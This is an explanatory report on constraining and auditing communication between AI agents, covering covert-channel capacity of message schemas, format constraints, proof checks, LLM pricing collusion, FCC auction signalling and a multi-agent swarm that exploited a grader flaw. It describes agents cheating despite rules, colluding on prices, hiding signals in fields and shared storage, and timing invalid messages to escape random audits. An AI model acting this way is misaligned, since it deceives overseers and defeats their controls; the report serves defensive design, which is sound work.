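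In one failed Game run, an agent's teammate reported that a warehouse had room for four units of sand. When the agent arrived, its own reading showed no room. It blamed the reading on a system delay, trusted its teammate and failed to deliver. A message field for the time of each observation might have helped, although it would also add capacity for hidden communication.

MASBench didn't test for hidden signals, and its Game format would not stop them. Software writes the STATE line and rejects invented coordinates and quantities, but the MSG line is a comment field. The paper didn't test the format without the MSG line, so its results don't show how well the agents would cooperate using fixed fields alone.

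### Do format constraints harm reasoning?

*Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) began the dispute by reporting that models reasoned worse when they had to answer in a format such as JSON. GPT-3.5 Turbo solved 76% of a set of school mathematics problems in plain text and 75% when asked for JSON of any kind, but only 49% when the prompt specified the schema.

Part of the drop in performance came from the order of the fields. When the task was to join the last letters of several words, every JSON-mode response from GPT-3.5 Turbo put the answer before the reason, so the model answered without reasoning first. Format restrictions did less harm, and sometimes helped, when the task was to choose from a list. For example, Gemini 1.5 Flash did much better in JSON mode at picking a diagnosis from 49 diseases.

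The software company dottxt replied that the comparison was unfair, according to *Constrained Decoding* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026). In 2025, Geng and colleagues measured the small gains mentioned earlier. Later studies separated two possible causes, asking for a format in the prompt and enforcing it with a mask.

In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) tested ten models and attributed most of the accuracy loss to the prompt. In the six open-weight models, asking for a format lowered accuracy by an average of 3.9 percentage points, and enforcing it with a mask lowered accuracy by another 1.6. Three newer closed models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano, lost almost no accuracy or improved when asked for a format without a mask. With a mask, GPT-5.4 nano still did well in JSON but far worse in other formats, losing 59 points on mathematics in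 XML.

*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reached the opposite conclusion with three models. Asking for JSON changed accuracy by between −3.4 and +5.7 points. Enforcing it lowered accuracy by 1.2 points for Qwen3-8B, 4.4 for gpt-oss-20b and 25.3 for Llama 3.1 8B. In *Token-Oriented Object Notation vs JSON* (2026), constraints raised one model's accuracy from 0% to 75%, but cut the first-attempt accuracy of the much larger Hermes 4 405B from 92.5% to 35%.

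In October, Nguyen and colleagues tested eleven open models and found that masking matched or improved accuracy when the prompt and the expected format stayed the same. They also offer a proof. If the correct output Y* has probability P(Y*) without the mask, its probability with the mask is

P(Y*) / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Z_T)

where Zₜ is the total probability of the permitted tokens at step t on the way to Y*. No Zₜ exceeds 1, so the probability of the correct output can't fall, provided that the constraint permits it and the reasoning before it stays the same.

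This is consistent with the example of the equation, because the proof counts a correct answer in the wrong format as wrong. Suppose that, without a mask, 80% of a model's answers are correct and in plain English, 10% are wrong and in plain English, and 10% are in JSON, half of them correct. Forcing the model to use JSON then raises its rate of correct JSON answers from 5% to 50%, as the proof predicts. But if correct answers in English also count, accuracy falls from 85% to 50%.

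The loss in performance therefore depends on whether the model has to reason inside the format, and it varies too much between models for designers to rely on a published average. They should run the real task with the mask on and off, using the same prompt, and compare both results with free text.

### Reasoning first, filling in the schema afterwards

The usual remedy is to let the model reason freely and apply the format only to its conclusion. Developers do this in several ways:

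- **A reason field.** The model writes its reasoning in a text field before the answer.
- **Two calls.** The model writes a free draft, and a second call turns the draft into the required format. Reddy and colleagues raised average accuracy from 32.9% to 43.5% in this way, across six models and four sets of problems. Nguyen and colleagues note that a second call nearly doubles the number of tokens.
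- **One call with a switch.** The mask starts only after the model produces a particular token. *Thinking Before Constraining* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) describes this method, which added fewer than 15 tokens in the team's later tests.

A reason field is free text, so the gateway has to remove it before delivering the message. Canonical form under RFC 8785 sorts fields by name, which puts "answer" before "reason". If the grammar imposes that order while the model is writing, the model has to answer before it reasons, which is the fault Tam and colleagues found. The model should write the reason first, and the gateway can sort the remaining fields afterwards.

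The switch can fail as well. *Constrained Tagging for Span Labeling* (2026) points out that a model may skip its reasoning and answer directly. Software that waits for the reasoning to end before applying constraints would then leave the whole answer unconstrained. A model that reaches its token limit while still reasoning produces no answer at all. The gateway's checks catch the unconstrained answer, but a missing answer counts as silence, which a dishonest agent could cause on purpose.

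For an overseer, this arrangement can be better than either free messages or a schema alone. The receiver gets only the fixed fields, while the overseer can read the draft and see why the agent rated a supplier 4. If the draft calls an offer poor and the report calls it good, the overseer has a reason to investigate. Some models keep their reasoning hidden, and a separate draft gives the overseer something to read. The draft doesn't prove the agent's motives, because a dishonest agent can write a harmless explanation for a choice it made as a signal. Other agents must not be able to read the logs, or the drafts become an unrestricted channel.

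### Waiting for proofs

Verification can slow agents down far more than a format does. The median delay of 27.5 seconds mentioned earlier applies when every message needs a full proof. When Tailor required a proof on only about one turn in six, the median delay on the other turns was 0.33 milliseconds.

If one turn in six is proved and a proved turn still takes 27.5 seconds, the average delay is a little under 5 seconds per turn, so the second figure doesn't describe the average turn. Over a conversation of 100 turns, proofs would take about 46 minutes if every turn were proved, or about 8 minutes if one in six were. Even the full delay hardly matters for a supplier report that the gateway releases once an hour. Tailor recommends proving every turn for work that can wait and only occasional turns for interactive use.

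Requiring proofs for fewer turns also gives less protection. If a fraction f of messages is invalid and an auditor checks m messages at random, the chance of finding at least one invalid message is 1 − (1 − f)ᵐ. With one message in ten invalid and 20 checks, the chance is 88%. But a sender needs only one invalid message to leak a yes-or-no secret, and a random check of one turn in six would miss it five times out of six. If the sender can predict which turns need a proof, it can avoid detection by sending invalid messages only on the other turns.

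### A comment field or a list of 16 reasons

Suppose the ordering agent's users complain that supplier reports leave out too much. One solution is to add a comment field of up to 100 characters. Each report could then carry up to 654 more bits with the 93-character alphabet used earlier, or about 100 more if the field accepts only ordinary English.

The alternative is a required field with 16 listed values, such as "price about to rise", "minimum order applies" and "stock depends on a shipment". One value means "nothing to add" and another means "something else, ask a person". This field adds log₂ 16 = 4 bits.

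The next table assumes that the gateway also checks the four original fields against the offer, leaving 15 acceptable reports, or 3.9 bits.

| Addition to the report | Most it adds | Total per report | Reports needed to leak a 256-bit key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 bits | 3.9 bits | 66 |
| One of 16 reasons | 4 bits | 7.9 bits | 33 |
| 100 characters, ordinary English only | about 100 bits | about 104 bits | 3 |
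| 100 characters, alphabet of 93 | about 654 bits | about 658 bits | 1 |

The list doubles the capacity of each report, so the designer would have to cut the cap from 32 reports to 16 to keep the total within 128 bits. A single report with the unrestricted comment would exceed that total.

The list also gives the ordering agent less information than a comment would. "Price about to rise" gives neither the date nor the amount. If the date matters, a separate date field adds at most 8.5 bits, or none if the gateway copies the date from the offer. The gateway may also be able to check some of the reasons against the offer. The company could draw up the list by allowing comments for a trial period, with no real secrets at stake, and seeing which reasons recur.

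### A way out for cases nobody foresaw

No list covers every case, and an agent without a suitable option will either pick a misleading one or send nothing. The value "something else, ask a person" lets it report that no option fits. When the agent chooses this value, the gateway holds the report and places no order. The agent's free-text explanation goes to a member of staff, not to the ordering agent. That person reads the offer, decides what to do and fills in the same fixed fields.

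The ordering agent learns at most that a referral took place, which the 4 bits already include. The reviewer's report could carry more information if the sender's explanation influences it, so the reviewer should work from the offer and not copy the sender's wording. The report also has to pass the gateway's checks, for the reasons given earlier about human edits.

Referrals take staff time, and a dishonest or faulty agent could send so many that people approve them without reading. A daily limit on referrals prevents this if anything over the limit waits instead of going through. With 24 reports a day and one in 20 referred, a reviewer would see about one case a day.

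Researchers don't appear to have measured how well such a route works between AI agents, so a company would have to keep its own record of how often agents use it and whether they were right to. If the same problem keeps coming up, the company can add it to the list of reasons, and a seventeenth reason would raise the field's capacity from 4 bits to 4.09.

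## Coordination outside the messages once they are restricted

A gateway controls only what agents send through it. Two agents with tightly restricted messages can still coordinate if both can open the same folder, or if each can see what the other does. They can also behave in the same harmful way without any signal, because each separately works out that doing so helps it reach its goal.

### High prices without any messages

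The clearest evidence comes from pricing. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024, last revised August 2026), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had two language-model agents set prices for two competing firms. The agents had no message channel, and nobody told them that their competitor was a computer. The researchers instructed them to maximise long-run profit and did not suggest that they cooperate.

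Each run lasted 300 periods. In every period, an agent saw both firms' prices and its own sales and profits for the last 100 periods, along with notes it had written for itself in the period before. It then explained its reasoning, updated the notes and set a price. A formula determined how many units each firm sold:

qᵢ = 100 × e^((2 − pᵢ)/0.25) / (e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1)

Here pᵢ is the firm's price, on a scale where each unit costs the firm 1. If each firm sets the price that maximizes its profit in a single period, given the other's price, the formula implies that each charges about 1.47 and earns about 22. A monopolist that owned both firms would charge about 1.92, and each firm would earn about 34.

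The high price is hard to sustain because either firm can earn more in the short run by undercutting the other. If one firm cut its price from 1.92 to 1.66, it would earn about 41 in that period, while the other's profit would fall to about 20. The other firm would then have a reason to cut its own price, and the resulting price war would lower both firms' profits.

Fish and colleagues tried two versions of the instructions with OpenAI's GPT-4, running each 21 times. One version repeated the importance of profit, and the other mentioned that undercutting the competitor usually means more sales. Prices ended above the competitive level with both versions. Prices were sometimes higher than a monopolist would charge when the instructions stressed profit. When the instructions mentioned undercutting, prices averaged 1.69 over the last 50 periods, about halfway between the competitive and monopoly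 prices.

The result held when the researchers repeated the experiment in February 2026 with GPT-5.2 and the instructions that stressed profit. The average price was 1.79, about 70% of the way to the monopoly level. Prices also stayed high when demand varied at random, when one firm had a better product, and when the two agents had different instructions. Telling agents to prefer earlier profits to later ones, which should weaken the threat of a future price war, left the average price almost unchanged at 1.685.

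The agents kept prices high partly to avoid a price war. Their plans contained 239 sentences that mentioned one, and 221 of these were closer in meaning to avoiding a price war than to starting one. To test whether this affected prices, the researchers reset runs to an earlier period and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent then set substantially higher prices. The agents also tended to respond to a competitor's price change by moving their own prices in the same direction, and this reaction faded over several periods.

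These were simulated markets with two firms. High prices don't prove that the agents meant to collude, and Fish and colleagues use "collusion" for the outcome, whatever the intention. A stricter message format would not have prevented that outcome, because the agents sent no messages and coordinated through prices. Prices can also carry other information. A choice among the 46 prices from 1.47 to 1.92, in steps of 0.01, can carry 5.5 bits per period.

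Agents can also coordinate on decisions other than prices. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), language-model agents chose how much of several goods to produce, and they divided the markets between them.

### Bids that named a market

US radio licence auctions provide a test of restricted formats with human bidders. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) auctions licences for many local markets at the same time. In its early auctions, bidders could type in any whole number of dollars, and after each round the FCC published every bid and who had made it. A bid was often hundreds of thousands of dollars or more, so changing the last three digits cost almost nothing. Bidders could use those digits to name any of the 493 markets, which is 8.9 bits per bid.

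In *Collusive Bidding in the FCC Spectrum Auctions*, Cramton and Schwartz (1999) searched the 23,157 bids in an auction that ran from August 1996 to January 1997. In one case, the companies US West and McLeod were competing for Rochester, Minnesota, market number 378. US West then outbid McLeod in Waterloo, Iowa, with a bid of $313,378, whose last three digits matched Rochester's market number. McLeod took Waterloo back at a higher price and bid for Rochester again. US West next outbid McLeod in Marshalltown, Iowa, with $62,378, which had the same ending, and McLeod gave up on Rochester.

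Six of the 153 bidders regularly used such signals, and they won about 40% of the spectrum, measured by the population it covered. On two of the three blocks of licences, they paid an average of $2.50 per person covered, compared with $4.34 for other bidders. Cramton and Schwartz acknowledge that this evidence is circumstantial. They found that prices were not noticeably lower on the licences that bidders won by signalling. They suspect that bidders signalled mainly where competition was fiercest, and that the threat of retaliation kept prices down elsewhere.

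Bidders didn't need the coded digits to retaliate. They won the licence they wanted in 12 of the 23 bouts of retaliation that used the digits, and in seven of the 14 that didn't. A sudden bid in a rival's market was clear enough when the two companies were already competing for another market.

The FCC later replaced typed bids with a menu. In two of the auctions that used one, the menu had nine amounts, which limited each bid to at most 3.2 bits and left no room for a market number. In 2008 the FCC also hid the bidders' names until the auction ended. Bajari and Yeo (2008), in *Auction Design and Tacit Collusion in FCC Spectrum Auctions*, compared bidding under these rules. They counted jump bids, which exceed the minimum by more than 5% and can serve as a warning to rivals. For the two most recent auctions, they also counted bouts of retaliation.

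| Auction began | Bidding rules | Jump bids | Bouts of retaliation, strictest test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | Typed bids, names public | 4.3% | not counted |
| 2000 | Menu of nine, names public | 1.0% | not counted |
| 2006 | Menu of nine, names public | 1.1% | 38 |
| 2008 | Shorter menu, names hidden | 0.03% | 17 |

Jump bids became less common after the menu was introduced, but retaliation continued. In 2006, Cavalier Wireless bid for Hawaii, where T-Mobile had been the highest bidder for about 60 rounds. T-Mobile reclaimed Hawaii and in the same round made its only bid for Columbia, Missouri, which Cavalier held. Cavalier took Columbia back and never bid for Hawaii again.

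Hiding the names seems to have helped more. Retaliation fell from 2.3 bouts per 1,000 bids in the 2006 auction to about 0.5 in the 2008 auction, which had more than twice as many bids. Bidders have difficulty punishing a rival they can't identify. Some of the 17 remaining bouts may be coincidences that fit the test.

Bajari and Yeo warn against reading too much into these differences. The auctions sold different licences to different companies, and the later ones had higher minimum prices. Part of the fall in jump bids in 2008 was automatic, because the menu sometimes offered only one amount. They couldn't rule out that bidders had found less obvious ways to coordinate, or had never colluded at all.

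### Air fares after a settlement

The airline case is less encouraging for restricted formats. In December 1992, the US Justice Department sued eight major airlines and the Airline Tariff Publishing Company, which ran their shared fare database. The case ended by 1994 with consent decrees (court-enforceable settlements) that limited the airlines' ability to communicate covertly through the database.

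In *Did the Airline Tariff Publishing Case Reduce Collusion?*, Miller (2010) compared parts of the market that the case was more likely to affect with parts it was less likely to affect. Fares fell in response to the investigation but rose after the settlement. She concluded that the case had "at best a temporary effect" on collusion.

Fares were lower while the airlines were under investigation, and they rose once the restrictions were in place. This suggests that scrutiny did more to keep fares down than the restricted format did, although a study of fares can't show what the airlines were thinking.

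After the settlement, airlines could still see each other's fares, and they still competed on many of the same routes. Ciliberto, in *Does Multimarket Contact Facilitate Tacit Collusion?*, reports that the more markets two US airlines share, the closer their prices are and the less those prices change. An airline that cuts a fare on one route can expect its rival to respond on another, as Cavalier found in Columbia. Miller found that the importance of multimarket contact also declined and then recovered.

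The FCC could hide the bidders' names, but airlines have to show their fares to customers. A designer of agents can often hide information as the FCC could, because many agents don't need to know which other agent took an action, or that any agent took it.

### Open channels or narrow ones

Some researchers think tight restrictions make the problem worse. Google DeepMind published *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms* on 3 September 2026. According to The Indian Express, the paper argues that agents without legitimate channels will set up unmonitored ones, and that developers should instead provide channels that are "attractive, structured, auditable, and monitored".

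In the experiment, described in *Import AI 472* (Clark, 2026), researchers gave 71 mathematical conjectures to 100 agents running on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The agents could post on a public board, send each other private messages and read a shared library, to which the system added every solution that the automatic grader accepted. Their instructions forbade cheating.

The agents solved 37 problems honestly in the first 57 minutes. One of them then found a flaw in the grader, and within another 27 minutes the group had "solved" the other 34. The agents divided as follows:

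| Group | Share of agents | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiters | 9% | Ignored the rule and cheated |
| Converts | 5% | Hesitated at first, then cheated |
| Whistleblowers | 24% | Refused, and warned others or complained |
| Unaware | 62% | Never noticed the flaw |

The whistleblowers used the same channels that had spread the cheating. They checked suspicious proofs in the library, alerted other agents and sent bug reports to the organisers. None of this stopped the cheating, because nobody read the reports during the run and the agents could not remove false proofs.

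The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* says that the behaviour recurred in independent runs, and concludes that cutting off communication would have removed the audit without preventing the cheating. The experiment doesn't establish this conclusion, because all the agents had all three channels and the published accounts mention no comparison run without them. If the library had been closed, the other agents that cheated would have had to learn of the flaw another way or find it themselves, which would probably have slowed them down.

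The claim that closed channels lead to hidden ones therefore appears to be inferred from events elsewhere. The independent evaluator METR reported in August 2026 that supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had exchanged messages on an unsanctioned board before and during an attack on the company Hugging Face. Clark describes an earlier incident in which OpenAI agents left 18,000 posts on a German wiki, mainly to help each other with their task. These incidents show that agents sometimes make a channel when they have none, but not how often agents with a good official channel would do the same.

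*The Mechanics of a Swarm* (2026) summarises DeepMind's argument that agents can catch each other cheating in a visible channel, and that a hidden channel removes this check. But the check only works if someone notices the cheating and can act on it. In DeepMind's run, 62 of the 100 agents noticed nothing, although the false proofs were in a library that all of them could read.

The same incidents are also used to argue for narrow channels. On this view, the isolation failed because agents that were meant to be separate could write where others could read. A larger official channel wouldn't have closed that gap, and it would have given dishonest agents more capacity in a place where their messages look normal. The FCC's experience supports combining the two measures, because retaliation continued under the menu and became rarer when the FCC also hid the names.

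Restricting only some of the routes agents can communicate through may be the worst option. Liu and Xia (2026), *Monitoring One Channel Is Not Communication Control*, found in a small game with trained agents that monitoring one route moved communication to the unmonitored one. Monitoring all routes removed most of that shift, but the agents still communicated.

DeepMind correctly argues that if a narrow channel's format leaves out something that honest agents need, they have a reason to look for another way to share it. The agents on the German wiki, for example, were looking for answers and techniques for their task. A designer should therefore treat attempts to get around a schema as a possible sign that a field is missing, as well as a security warning.

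The two positions are compatible on most points, since a schema enforced by a gateway is structured, auditable and monitored. They differ on how freely agents should be able to talk to each other. An agent doesn't need that freedom to report misconduct, because it can write privately to a member of staff, as it does when no value in the schema fits. Someone has to read these reports while the agents are still working, and DeepMind's arrangement failed at this step. Isolated agents can't inspect each other's work, so the designer needs a separate auditor to do it.

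### Checks beyond the message channel

A reviewer can begin with the constant-message control from the earlier tests, in which the gateway replaces every message with the same one, but measure the forbidden action instead of trying to recover a secret. Suppose the test agent knows which days the human reviewer is away and the planner doesn't. With constant messages, the planner should attempt a forbidden merge no more often on those days than on others. If it attempts more on those days, it is learning about the absence from something other than the messages.

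The next step is to run each agent in its own copy of the system, where it can't observe the other. If the planner then attempts the merge equally often on all days, the link depended on something the agents shared. If it still attempts forbidden merges, the cause is the model, its instructions or its rewards, and no restriction on communication will remove it.

To find the link, the reviewer can close the shared routes one at a time and then all together. Closing them only one at a time could mislead, because agents may switch to a route that is still open. Chu's survey of agent security divides an agent system into seven layers, including memory, tools and coordination between agents. It makes the related argument that a control in one layer can't detect an attack confined to another.

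**Shared storage.** The reviewer should list every place where one agent can write and another can read, including folders, caches, logs, databases and long-term memory. Each is a channel, and its capacity is calculated the same way as for messages. If the test agent can keep or delete each of ten temporary files, and the planner can see which remain, the 1,024 possible combinations can carry 10 bits, compared with 3 for a choice among the eight prepared reports. File names, sizes and dates add more capacity.

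Giving each agent its own storage closes this route. Agents that have to share files can submit them through the gateway under a schema. The test should also continue into later sessions. Chu describes how a document that an agent reads today can corrupt its memory and change what it does weeks later in an unrelated task.

**Tool side effects.** A tool can change something that another agent sees, even if the agents never exchange a file. Suppose the test agent can book any one of eight test machines and the planner can see which is busy. The choice of machine carries 3 bits. If trusted software assigns the machine, the planner can learn only whether the test agent made a booking, which is 1 bit. A booking every hour, whether or not the agent needs it, would remove that bit too.

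To find such effects, the reviewer can call each tool from one agent's account and record everything that changes in the other's, including error messages, remaining quotas and delays. Tools that can reach the internet need particular care, because agents can exchange messages through any outside page that accepts text.

**Common feedback.** Agents that see the same prices, scores or sales figures can react to each other through them, as the pricing agents did. A reviewer can test for this as Fish and colleagues did, by resetting a run to an earlier point, changing one agent's action and keeping everything else the same. If the other agents repeatedly respond in a way that punishes the change, the feedback is helping to sustain their conduct.

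The designer can then delay the feedback, report only totals, or hide which agent did what. The designer also needs to compare the outcome with what competition would produce. In the pricing experiment, a price of 1.79 is recognizable as too high only after calculating that competition would give 1.47.

Rewards are part of the feedback agents receive. In DeepMind's experiment, each problem closed as soon as one agent submitted an accepted answer, so honest agents saw the remaining problems disappear while they worked. Clark reports that some honest agents started cheating after losing repeatedly to cheats. Giving credit only after an independent check would have removed much of the pressure to cheat.

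Two agents that meet often have time to develop a convention and chances to reward or punish each other. The airline evidence suggests that the number of separate markets in which two airlines meet also matters. The reviewer should record how often each pair of agents works together and on how many kinds of task, then compare how long-standing and new pairs behave. If the long-standing pairs break more rules, the designer can rotate partners and clear the notes that agents keep about each other.

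Rotation helps less when all the agents run on the same model, because a new partner may reason the same way the old one did. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, warns that misbehaviour may be correlated across copies of a model, and that a group of agents may be unsafe even if each is safe alone. The reviewer should therefore test the agents in groups of the size the company plans to use, once with copies of one model and once with a mixture of models.
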